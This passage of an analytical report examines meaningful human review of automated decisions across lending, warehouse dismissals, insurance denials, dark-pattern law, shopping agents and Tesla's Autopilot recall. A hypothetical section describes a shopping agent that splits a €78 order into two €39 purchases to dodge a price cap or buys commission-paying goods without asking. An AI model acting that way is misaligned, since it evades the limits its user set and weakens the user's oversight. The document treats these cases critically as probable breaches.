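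The phrase "commercially reasonable" weakens the right to human review, because a bank might claim that reviewing the refusal of a $600 loan costs more than it could ever earn from the loan. That claim is plausible for a full investigation, but less so for 10 minutes with a tax return. The attorney general must adopt rules on these rights by 1 January 2027 and could narrow the phrase. Federal credit law already requires notices after a refusal, and Colorado accepts those notices in place of its own if they contain the same information, but the bank would still have to offer the review.

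The law's review right also mostly does not apply to organisations covered by federal health privacy law, including health insurers.

### Amazon's warehouse and California's SB 947

In a 2018 letter to the US National Labor Relations Board, a lawyer for Amazon described how the company tracked the productivity of workers at a Baltimore warehouse. The lawyer wrote that the system automatically generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". The Verge published the letter in 2019. Amazon denied that an automatic system dismissed anyone and said that supervisors could override the process.

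Both statements could be accurate. A system can issue a termination without consulting anyone while a supervisor keeps the power to cancel it. Amazon said it dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers at the warehouse for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018, when about 2,500 people worked there full-time. This figure does not show whether supervisors used their power. They may have had little influence if they cancelled 10 of 310 proposed terminations, but they were using the override regularly if they cancelled 600 of 900. An investigator would need the number of proposals, the number of cancellations and the reasons for each.

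The data included "time off task", the minutes a worker's scanner was idle. A supervisor who saw only that number could check the arithmetic but not why the scanner was idle. The worker might have been resting or helping an injured colleague, or the scanner might have broken.

California's No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer that "primarily relies" on such a system must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the output. If the reviewer cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

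SB 947 goes further than Amazon's override. By Amazon's account, a termination could presumably stand if the supervisor did nothing, whereas SB 947 requires someone to find support for the output before the employer acts on it.

How much supporting information the reviewer needs is harder to determine. Shortly before Newsom signed the bill, the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) explained that the reviewer could use the data behind the system's output "or other relevant supporting information", including managers' evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. An earlier version also required an "independent investigation", according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

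Checking a scanner score against the scanner's own log would show only that the system had added up the minutes correctly, and would not reveal the broken scanner. A careful employer should therefore check the system's data against at least one source that does not come from the same sensors. A court could hardly call an output corroborated if the reviewer had only read it twice, but the "or" in CDF Labor Law's account gives employers room to argue that rereading is enough.

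The word "primarily" will also cause disputes. An employer could say that a low productivity score only drew attention to a worker whom the manager then dismissed for other reasons. The timing of the documents would help test this claim. If the manager wrote the critical evaluation the day after the score arrived, the score was probably the main basis for the dismissal.

After the decision, the worker must receive a written notice stating that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the result. The notice must also name a contact and tell workers that they can ask for a description of the data used about them. The employer does not have to tell workers in advance which systems it uses, a requirement in an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025. Workers who do not know that the system is recording their idle minutes will not think to note why their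 scanner was idle.

However good the human review is, an employer may not use automated decision systems to infer protected characteristics, or to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it.

SB 947 does not cover loan applicants, but it could protect a loan officer in California. If a bank scores its officers on files per hour and dismisses those who fall behind, an officer who takes longer to check doubtful refusals would look slow. The person reviewing the dismissal would have to corroborate that score, and the refusals the officer had corrected would be a good reason to find it misleading.

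### Cigna and the time a review takes

The best-known dispute about the speed of human review concerns the US health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare patients' diagnoses with the tests and procedures that the company would pay for. Company doctors then signed the denials, rejecting more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022 and spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

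An average of 1.2 seconds per review makes it implausible that Cigna's doctors opened the patients' records. At that rate, 300,000 reviews took 100 hours in total, whereas three minutes per review would have required 15,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it was possible to submit 50 denials in about 10 seconds.

Cigna disputed the report. It described PxDx as a simple tool for paying doctors faster and said the review did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. However, a patient who has already had the test may still have to pay for it. The defence has some merit for routine claims, since no doctor needs to study a file to see that a billing code is missing. It is less convincing where the plan promised a judgment about medical necessity.

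Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. The judge was deciding whether the claims were legally adequate, so the ruling did not establish that the allegations were true.

California's SB 1120, in effect since 1 January 2025, prohibits algorithms from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. The law covers other software as well as AI, so an insurer cannot avoid it by calling its tool a simple code-matching system. It also covers reviews after treatment.

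SB 1120 sensibly does not set a minimum time for each review. A fixed minimum would be too long for a simple claim and too short for a difficult one, and doctors could satisfy it by leaving the file open while they did something else. But the duty to consider the patient's history implies a minimum, because a doctor cannot read a medical history in 1.2 seconds.

### The loan officer's review

The laws and cases set broadly similar requirements for human review. The reviewer needs relevant information, time to use it, the competence to judge it and the authority to change the result. The organisation also needs a record showing that these conditions made a difference. No law in the table explicitly requires all five, but a review that fails badly on any of them is hard to call meaningful.

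The loan officer has poor information because the screen no longer shows when a score is doubtful, and the officer can judge the tool's income figure only by comparing it with the applicant's documents. To meet a standard like Colorado's, the bank would have to give the officer easy access to those documents and explain the main factors behind each refusal.

The time an officer needs for a review depends on the file. At four minutes each, an officer gets through 120 files in an eight-hour day without a break. Four minutes may be enough for an employee with three identical payslips, but not for a self-employed applicant with two years of accounts. The bank could give doubtful files more time and clear ones less if officers could tell them apart. The low-confidence warning would have helped them do so, and removing it made the shortage of time worse.

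The bank should be able to show that these particular loan officers are competent, that is, that they can read a set of accounts and understand the tool's score. Uber lost on this point in Amsterdam because it could not describe its reviewers' qualifications.

The review fails completely on authority, and improvements elsewhere would not make up for that. A month of training would make a bank's officers better informed, but they could still only press "Confirm" if the override button stayed greyed out.

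The record would confirm the failure, because the outcome matches the tool's proposal in every completed file. The bank cannot explain this by saying that the officers agreed, because they had no way to record disagreement. A useful record would include the tool's proposal, the officer's decision, the evidence the officer opened and the reason for any change. Hennis suggests that reviewers should depart from the system often enough to prove that the override route is real. Too few departures are a reasonable warning sign, but a quota would be a mistake because officers would start changing correct decisions to meet it.

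In the EU, the applicant therefore has a strong argument that the refusal was solely automated. The bank must then show that automating the decision was necessary for the contract, or rely on consent or a specific law. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must also provide human intervention. In the UK, the applicant should get the statutory safeguards. In Colorado, the way the bank made the first decision matters less, and from January 2027 the applicant can ask for a meaningful review of that decision.

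A working override under Article 14 of the AI Act would help the bank's case but would not settle whether its human review is real. Tristan Radtke argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues, 2025) that the Act's oversight duties and Article 22 of the GDPR may work well together, but that oversight depends on effective tools in practice. Even if the vendor provides a button that works, whether the officer took a real part in a particular refusal depends on what happened with that file.

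For the same reason, repairing the button would not cure the refusals the bank has already sent. If the tool refused an applicant in March, that refusal does not become a human decision just because an officer could have changed it in April. The bank would have to reopen the case and give it to someone who can read the accounts, reach a different conclusion and issue the loan. If the bank has hidden the appeal form, applicants face a separate obstacle because they can't find out how to request this review.

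## Checking consumer screens and AI agents for obstructed controls

Suppose a bank has staff who review automated refusals, but puts the request form five menus deep on its website, while the refusal page has a large button for applying for a credit card instead. An applicant who gives up before finding the form never gets a review, although the bank never refused one. Other companies bury the opt-out from automated decisions, the link that cancels a subscription, or the switch that stops an AI agent from spending a customer's money.

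Not all of these designs are unlawful, though people would call them all dark patterns. Whether a design is unlawful depends on who runs the screen, which choice the design hinders and, under some laws, how much harder that choice is to make than the one the company prefers.

### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) looks like a general ban. Online platforms may not design, organise or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article lets the European Commission issue guidelines on particular practices, including making it harder to leave a service than to join it.

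The bank's refusal page fits that description, but the bank is not an online platform. The term covers services that store what users post and show it to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. Article 25 also exempts most small platforms.

A second gap affects the large platforms too. Article 25 does not apply to practices covered by the GDPR or by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's 2005 law on how businesses treat consumers. "Covered" could mean that the other law prohibits the practice, or only that the practice falls within its subject matter. The 2005 directive deals with almost everything a business does to sell to consumers, so under the second reading Article 25 would rarely apply. SVR Verbraucherfragen's *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a policy brief from a German advisory council on consumer affairs, cites this uncertainty as an example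 of why better enforcement alone is not enough.

Article 25 is easiest to apply to choices that have little to do with buying. In preliminary findings in October 2025, the Commission objected to the steps Facebook and Instagram users had to take to report illegal content, and described parts of the design as dark patterns. It also found that users could appeal a moderation decision but apparently could not explain why they thought it was wrong or add evidence.

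An Amsterdam case from the same month is closer to an override. Facebook and Instagram users could switch from a feed based on profiling to a chronological one, but the apps kept switching back. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, which owns both apps. The judge held that a choice which does not last defeats the DSA's aim of giving users control, and ordered Meta to preserve users' choice of feed. Meta said it would appeal. The ruling also drew on DSA rules specific to recommendation systems, so it does not establish that apps must keep every setting after an update.

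### The bank's hidden request form

The refused applicant has a better argument under the GDPR. Article 12 requires an organisation to facilitate the exercise of people's rights, including the right to human intervention after a solely automated decision. Making the applicant go through five menus hinders the exercise of that right. But the applicant must first show that the refusal was solely automated, and the bank will again cite the loan officer's role.

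The 2005 directive treats onerous barriers to a consumer's contractual rights as a sign of an aggressive practice. That would help a borrower who cannot find out how to cancel the insurance sold with a loan, but it is less useful to a refused applicant, who has no contract. Since June 2026, Article 16e of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has also restricted manipulative interfaces when traders conclude financial contracts at a distance. The bank could argue that this article does not cover a refusal, because the bank was declining to conclude a contract.

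Cancellation is better covered. Osborne Clarke cites Commission guidance that unsubscribing should be as easy as subscribing and that a trader who ignores this may be guilty of a misleading omission or an aggressive practice. Germany and France go further and require a cancel button on websites that sell subscriptions. ECC-Net, the network of European Consumer Centres, wants consumers to be able to end any online subscription within two or three clicks.

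A click limit is easy to check, but a company could easily meet it and still hide cancellation by putting it two clicks away, behind a link labeled "Membership benefits".

### California's symmetry rule

Under California's privacy regulations, the path to a more protective option must not be longer, more difficult or more time-consuming than the path to a less protective one. A banner offering "Accept all" and "More information" breaks this rule because users can accept everything with one click but can't refuse with one. A choice between "Yes" and "Ask me later" also breaks it.

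An auditor can apply this rule by timing each choice and counting its steps. In March 2025 the state's privacy agency penalised Honda over a cookie tool that took two steps to turn advertising cookies off and one to turn them on. Two months later it penalised the clothing retailer Todd Snyder, whose opt-out had not worked for 40 days. The retailer had relied on a vendor's tool without checking it, and the agency did not accept that as an excuse. A bank that blamed its software vendor for a broken opt-out could expect the same response.

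The regulations define a dark pattern by its effect. The designer's intent is relevant but not decisive, and an accidental obstruction can become a violation if the business knows about it and leaves it in place.

From January 2027, these design rules will also apply to requests to opt out of automated technology used for significant decisions. A business need not offer that opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer, but the appeal must be easy to use. As with California's test for human involvement, most bank loans fall under the exemption for federally regulated financial data, but landlords and employers have no such exemption.

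### The Federal Trade Commission's approach

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no statute on dark patterns. It relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices and on the 2010 Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires companies that charge people repeatedly online to give them a simple way to stop the charges.

The FTC used both against Amazon in 2023. It alleged that customers could join Prime, Amazon's subscription service, with one or two clicks but had to get through four pages, six clicks and 15 options to cancel. Amazon staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's epic. Amazon settled in September 2025 without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to let people cancel easily by the same method they had used to join.

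The FTC had also tried to make that principle a general rule, known as "click to cancel". A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis. The Amazon case did not depend on the rule, but without it, a company whose cancellation process is less difficult than Amazon's could more easily argue that the process is simple enough.

Apple's 2014 settlement of FTC charges over children's in-app purchases is a better guide to software that buys things. Apple did not tell parents that entering a password for one purchase opened a 15-minute window in which a child could make more. The settlement required Apple to obtain express, informed consent before charging people, and to let those who consented to future charges withdraw that consent at any time. An agent that treats approval of one purchase as permission for the next 10 would raise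 the same objection.

If no subscription is involved and nobody has lied, the FTC must show unfairness. It has to prove that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A company that buries a setting in a menu will argue that customers could have avoided the injury by opening the menu.

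### How much obstruction changes what people do

Experiments suggest that many people never open the menu that contains a control. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues had 40 people browse the web with an extension that showed different designs of cookie notice. Moving the opt-out button from the first page to a later one raised the share of consents by 22 to 23 percentage points. It made no difference whether the notice blocked the page or sat at the edge.

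The experiment isolates the effect of moving a control one level down, but the sample was small and cookie choices have low stakes. Luguri and Strahilevitz tested a choice involving money in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They told 1,963 Americans that they had been signed up for an identity-theft protection plan that would be free at first and then have a monthly fee. Participants could accept or decline the plan on one of three randomly assigned sets of screens.

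| Screens | Share who accepted |
|---|---|
| "Accept" or "Decline" | 11.3 per cent |
| Mild: acceptance recommended, refusal behind "Other options", then further questions | 25.8 per cent |
| Aggressive: the same, plus several pages with a countdown before people could refuse | 41.9 per cent |

The aggressive screens nearly quadrupled acceptance, but they combined obstruction with loaded wording, so the table does not show how much the obstruction contributed. A second experiment tested the techniques separately, and obstruction was among the most effective, along with hidden information and trick questions. The price of the plan mattered much less than the design of the screens, which weakens the argument that people will search harder for a control when money is involved.

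The aggressive screens also made people angry, while the mild ones caused no comparable backlash. A company that counts complaints would therefore notice the countdown pages but miss the mild screens, which still more than doubled acceptance.

Neither experiment involved an AI agent. A person setting up an agent may pay more attention than someone dismissing a cookie notice. But a setting that people need only occasionally, months after choosing it, is probably easier to lose track of than a button they are looking for at that moment.

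### The ban proposed in the Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, so nobody can rely on it against a company today.

Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", as quoted by the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. It would cover the bank's website and absorb Article 16e. Because the article says "likely", an authority should not have to find customers whom the page actually deceived. The bank could still argue that asking for a review is not economic behaviour, though an applicant who asks for one is plainly still trying to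 get a loan.

An annex would ban 10 designs in all circumstances, without any inquiry into their effect. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) mentions fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* (Dolejš) adds false scarcity, presenting refusal as the wrong choice, and making a highlighted option look like the only one. The ban on this last design would cover a refusal page that appeared to offer only the credit card. It is less clear whether the annex would cover a review form placed behind five menus, since an applicant who asks for a review is not refusing an offer.

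The Commission could add designs to this list without new legislation. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power and want it extended to the offline practices on the wider blacklist. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's authority to extend outright bans this way will probably be disputed, since EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation for the legislature.

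Article 29 is the proposal's nearest equivalent to Vietnam's ban on obstructing human control. Sibony and colleagues summarize it as prohibiting any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the proposal's chapter on digital fairness. Like the Vietnamese ban, it depends on other provisions to define what it protects. A trader would therefore breach it by hiding a control that the chapter requires, but probably not by hiding an optional one.

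The proposal does not settle how its rules fit with the DSA. Article 25 of the DSA gives way to the 2005 directive, and the Commission wants references to that directive to mean the new regulation. But according to *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), the new regulation is supposed to give way to laws such as the DSA where they overlap. Read literally, each law gives way to the other. The sensible reading is that Article 25 ceases to apply first, which leaves no overlap, but the legislators should say so in the text.

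### Who decides what a shopping agent buys

Articles 26 and 27 cover software that concludes contracts for consumers. Freshfields gives as examples printers that reorder their own ink and virtual assistants that buy according to preset settings. Europe's consumer organisations had asked for clearer rules on such contracts in BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

The definition covers software that can make decisions with legal effects for its user without human intervention. A system still counts if the user approves every purchase, so a trader could not escape the rules by adding a "Confirm" click, although organisations can sometimes avoid Article 22 of the GDPR that way. Simple tools that follow fixed rules may also count.

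Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) sets out what Article 26 would require of a trader that offers an agent to consumers. On first use, the consumer must expressly choose one of three settings:

- confirm every contract that the agent proposes
- confirm only some, according to criteria such as a maximum price
- confirm none, so that the agent buys on its own

The consumer may change this choice at any time. Dolejš adds that the trader must provide accessible, understandable tools for adjusting the agent and must confirm the choice in a durable form such as an email. Before asking for approval, the agent must show key information, including the price and the seller's identity.

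Regardless of the setting, if the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest with the seller, the agent must disclose this and obtain the consumer's confirmation. Legal 500 points out that an agent funded by subscriptions could therefore act alone, while one funded by commissions would have to ask each time.

Article 27 relaxes the duties to provide information when software acts for both buyer and seller. A consumer who has chosen not to confirm purchases may learn the price only after the sale. Using an agent does not waive consumer rights, so the consumer could still override the agent's decision by withdrawing from the online purchase within the usual 14 days. This would work for a kettle but not for fresh fish or a concert ticket, which EU law excludes from the right to withdraw.

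Financial services fall outside Article 26. If the bank offered an agent that took out loans for its customers, they would have no right under this article to confirm each one first, although a mistaken loan can do far more damage than buying a kettle by mistake. The general ban in Article 10 would still cover the agent's screens.

US courts have started to consider who legally makes a purchase when an AI agent places the order. In August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted an injunction that Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity. On the evidence before it, the court held that under federal computer-crime law, the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems. The case was not about settings, but if the law treats an agent's acts as the user's own, a user who cannot find the override control has more to lose.

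### A price cap and a buried setting

For example, a customer's shopping agent might be allowed to spend up to €40 per purchase on its own but have to ask before spending more. The home screen has a switch marked "Ask me first", which makes the agent seek approval for every purchase. An update then moves the switch to the fifth level of the settings menu and puts "Raise my limit" in its place.

A month later the agent buys the wrong coffee filters for the third time, and the customer wants to approve every future purchase. Formally, the customer still has the right to change the choice. The agent's provider will point out that the price cap still works and that nobody removed the switch.

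If the proposal were law, the customer could object on two grounds. Article 26 requires an accessible tool, and moving it from the home screen in March to five menus down in April made it less accessible without benefiting the customer. Article 29 would cover the redesign because the redesign undermines the right to change the setting. Article 26 does not seem to contain a symmetry rule like California's, but counting steps in both directions would still be good evidence, since giving the agent more freedom takes one tap and giving it less takes at least five.

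The provider might have an innocent explanation, such as a small screen or a switch that almost nobody used. An investigator should ask for the usage figures from before the update and the design team's records of the change. If 4 per cent of customers used the switch each month before the move and 0.5 per cent did afterwards, while searches for it on the help pages rose, customers still wanted to use it.

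Other versions of the update would raise different problems:

| What the agent or its update does | Probable result under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Resets every customer to "buy without asking" | Breach of Article 26, because the provider has replaced an express choice with its own |
| Asks about a €52 kettle without naming the seller | Breach of the duty to inform before approval |
| Buys a €30 lamp from a shop that pays the provider commission, without asking | Breach even though the lamp is under the cap |
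| Splits a €78 order into two contracts of €39 | Each contract respects the cap, so Article 29 offers the better argument |

The reset is the easiest to prove, because the email confirming the original choice shows what the customer asked for. The split order is the hardest, because two purchases from different shops may be reasonable and a limit on each purchase does not limit the week's spending. The case becomes strong if the agent splits orders only when the combined total would have triggered a question.

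Until the proposal becomes law, a European customer would have to argue that burying the switch was a misleading omission or an aggressive practice under the 2005 directive. An independent agent that only shops is probably not an online platform, so the DSA would not help. In the United States, the FTC could compare the reset with Apple's 15-minute window, but a case based only on the buried switch would be harder to make. California's symmetry rule concerns privacy choices, so it would apply only if the switch also controlled the customer's data.

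### Whether settings leave the work to users

Critics of the proposal doubt that more settings will help. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the digital rights network EDRi, directs this criticism mainly at Article 17, which covers features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Companies would largely have to provide an off switch, and users would have to find it. The Commission considered turning such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

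Domínguez de Olazábal cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58 per cent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in to these features. Because these respondents already favoured EU action, the figure is weak evidence of what consumers in general want. The cookie experiment is stronger support because it shows how much a company's placement of the button matters.

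The history of cookie banners also supports the critics' case. Nouwens and colleagues examined UK websites that used the five most popular consent tools and found that only 11.8 per cent met the minimum requirements the researchers had drawn from European law. People had a legal right to refuse, but companies made refusing tedious. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, warns that one of the new rules could become the next cookie banner.

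Article 26 avoids part of this problem, because the agent asks once and cannot treat silence as consent. But it asks at a bad time, before the customer has seen it make a mistake. Someone who wants to finish setting up the app may well choose "confirm none" and never return to the menu. A better rule might have the choice expire after a few months, or require the agent to ask again after a refund. The draft lets consumers limit how long their choice lasts, but again they have to think of it themselves. Christoph Busch, a law professor whose research the Commission's impact assessment draws on, is more positive and considers the agent rules the most innovative part of the proposal.

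Traders have the opposite worry, that the rules will make agents tiresome to use, because a customer who has to approve every printer cartridge might as well order it themselves. Thirty approvals a month at 20 seconds each take only 10 minutes, but the effect on attention matters more. A customer who taps "Confirm" that often will soon stop reading, and the approvals will then do little to protect the household budget, just as the loan officer's review does little to protect applicants. This is a good reason to let people confirm only expensive or unusual purchases, which the second setting allows, but it does not justify hiding the first setting from people who want it.

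The rule on commissions is harder on traders. An agent that earns a small fee from most shops would have to ask the customer before buying nearly anything there, even if the customer had chosen to let it buy alone. The provider could charge a subscription instead, but customers who can't afford one would be left with an agent that keeps interrupting them. Still, a customer who lets an agent buy alone presumably expects it to look for the best offer, and a commission gives the provider a reason to favor other offers.

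In October 2025, before the proposal appeared, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) opposed any new rules, arguing that the problems came from weak and inconsistent enforcement and that the EU should enforce its existing laws first. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but concludes that new rules are needed because authorities have had to prove unfairness case by case and the practices have spread anyway.

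The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls short for redesigning every consumer website and app. Traders asking for more time can cite the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties as a precedent. But they can also prepare during the legislative process, and under one timetable the law would be fully binding only by 2030. A year seems enough to put a confirmation switch back on a home screen, but it may be too short for a retailer whose ordering system was never built to wait for a customer's approval. A longer transition for such systems would harm consumers less than a weaker rule.

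## Checking warnings and claims of control: the driver-assistance cases

Shopping agents and loan tools are too new to have produced many rulings on whether their users really had control, but driver assistance has a longer history. Regulators have studied hundreds of crashes in which a person could have taken over from the software but did not, and they have examined both the warnings in the car and the claims in the advertising. Most of the cases concern Tesla.

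### What the driver has to do

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must supervise it constantly. Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that adjusts speed to the traffic ahead. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the driver must keep their hands on the wheel, watch the road, and steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it.

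Unlike the loan officer's dead button, these controls work. But the brake pedal can help only after the driver notices the danger, just as the Boeing 737 MAX's cutout switches could help only after the pilots identified the fault. Attention warnings are meant to keep the driver ready to take over. If the system detects no hand on the wheel, it shows a message, then sounds an alert, and eventually stops assisting. Newer cars also have a cabin camera that can detect a driver looking away.

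In Quartz's *Tesla is allowing no-hands driving with Autopilot*, Fisher of Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, recalls that the 2015 version of Autopilot waited about three minutes before its first warning. Tesla later cut this delay to 30 seconds, but it kept changing between software updates.

At 100 km/h (62 mph), a car covers about 28 metres a second, so it travels 5 kilometres in three minutes and more than 800 metres in 30 seconds. If a stationary obstacle comes into view five seconds ahead, about 139 metres away, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, stops after about 97 metres. A driver who takes three seconds to look up from a phone before reacting hits the obstacle at more than 80 km/h (50 mph). Few hazards will coincide with a warning, so the warnings have to keep the driver watching the road between them.

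### The Autopilot recall

In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, began investigating 11 incidents involving Teslas on Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles. It went on to review 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside about half, for example because another driver was at fault or the data were too thin. The other 467 fell into three groups, as NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) explains:

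| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident and the car left the road | 111 |

Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In 59 of these, an attentive driver would have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those 59, at least 10 seconds before. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents where the agency could reconstruct the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

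These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks. The checks measured a usual sign of attention, such as pressure on the wheel, which a driver could apply while looking elsewhere. A bank that counts presses of "Confirm" as evidence of review makes the same mistake.

The figures come only from crashes and leave out every occasion when a driver took over in time, so they don't show that Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it. NHTSA also acknowledged that gaps in Tesla's data made the true crash rate uncertain. It could still establish that many of the crashes were avoidable and that the warnings had not kept the drivers ready to avoid them.

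Other crashes followed accidental overrides. A driver who turned the wheel hard enough cancelled Autosteer, but the cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed with nobody steering, because the driver hadn't realised they now had to steer. NHTSA analysed 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened within five seconds of the override. An override is therefore incomplete if the person can't tell afterwards which tasks the machine is still doing.

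The agency also found that Autopilot resisted manual steering and switched Autosteer off when the driver persisted. Other manufacturers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. Tesla's design made small corrections tiresome, which could discourage drivers from making them.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars. In its recall report, Tesla conceded that in certain circumstances Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but said that it did not concur with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation. When NHTSA closed the case in April 2024, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a role.

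US law requires a recall for any defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, so NHTSA did not have to find a rule that required a particular warning. Vietnam's ban on erasing warnings, by contrast, covers only mandatory ones.

### Whether the remedy worked

Tesla sent the remedy to cars as a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out its five parts:

| Problem | Tesla's change |
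|---|---|
| Drivers cancel Autosteer without realising it | An optional mode in which steering by hand also switches off cruise control, so that the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as they switch it on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after repeated forced disengagements |
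| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 per cent, had received the update by January 2026. That is an excellent completion rate, but it doesn't show whether the update made a difference. NHTSA had already opened a second inquiry in April 2024 to find that out.

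NHTSA had several reasons for doubt. Twenty cars with the update had crashed, and the crashes included all three types the agency had identified. When its engineers tested cars with the cabin camera obscured, they found no difference in when the warnings began. The first change in the table was off by default in cars already on the road, so owners had to turn it on in a menu and could turn it off again while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring and released other updates that seemed to address the same kinds of crash. NHTSA wanted to know why those other updates were not part of the recall.

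Twenty crashes can't show whether the remedy failed, because nobody outside Tesla knew how many miles the updated cars had driven on Autopilot. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly Autopilot mileage with and without the remedy. Tesla's first answer is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). The inquiry appears to still be open.

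The optional setting is the easiest part of the remedy to criticise. NHTSA had found that drivers did not know when they had cancelled Autosteer, and a driver unaware of this problem has no reason to look for a menu item that solves it. The same difficulty would arise if the loan tool's vendor restored the low-confidence warning but left it off by default.

NHTSA is separately investigating Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system, which also requires constant supervision. The agency is examining whether FSD fails to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs its view, and so fails to warn the driver. It has linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) suggested that the drivers may not have known that the system was impaired or that they were responsible for intervening.

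The letter asks Tesla how much time passes between the obstruction coming into view and the system recognising it, between recognition and the alert, and between the alert and the system disengaging. An auditor of the loan tool could ask the same about a doubtful score. If the tool flags a file only in an overnight report, after the refusal letter has gone out, the warning comes too late.

### Settings and products that silence warnings

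In 2023 NHTSA learned that some Teslas had a setting that let drivers use Autopilot for extended periods without a prompt to touch the wheel. Donaldson (2023), then the agency's acting chief counsel, ordered Tesla to state under oath how many customers' cars had the setting and how many had it turned on. Tesla also had to explain why it had installed the setting outside its engineering fleet and report whether any of those cars had crashed or nearly crashed. The agency worried that more drivers would try to activate the setting now that the public knew about it.

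The order contains questions but no finding that Tesla broke the law. Still, it shows that a regulator may hold a manufacturer to account for a relaxed mode that few people know about. The loan tool's vendor could expect similar questions if it had built a hidden option to suppress warnings, even if only one bank used it.

Fisher considers cameras better than steering-wheel sensors at ensuring that drivers pay attention. If a camera reliably detects where a driver is looking, Tesla could drop some of the wheel prompts and still supervise the driver better than before. Tesla would have to show that camera monitoring works on real drivers, including at night and when something blocks the camera.

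Other companies have sold products that suppress the warnings. In 2018 NHTSA sent a cease-and-desist letter to the seller of a device whose main function was to disable Tesla's hands-on-wheel warning. NHTSA's *Consumer Advisory* describes such aftermarket devices as motor vehicle equipment, which puts them under the agency's authority. Federal law also bars car makers, dealers and repair shops from knowingly disabling equipment that a safety standard requires, but no federal standard required this warning. The agency relied instead on the danger to customers and other road users.

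Its powers cover only vehicles and their equipment. If a firm sold banks a script that pressed "Confirm" automatically, a lawyer would have to challenge the script under the bank's own oversight duties.

### What Tesla's names promised in California

Drivers weigh a prompt to watch the road against what they have already heard about the car. NHTSA observed that the name "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control, while other carmakers used words such as "assist" or "team".

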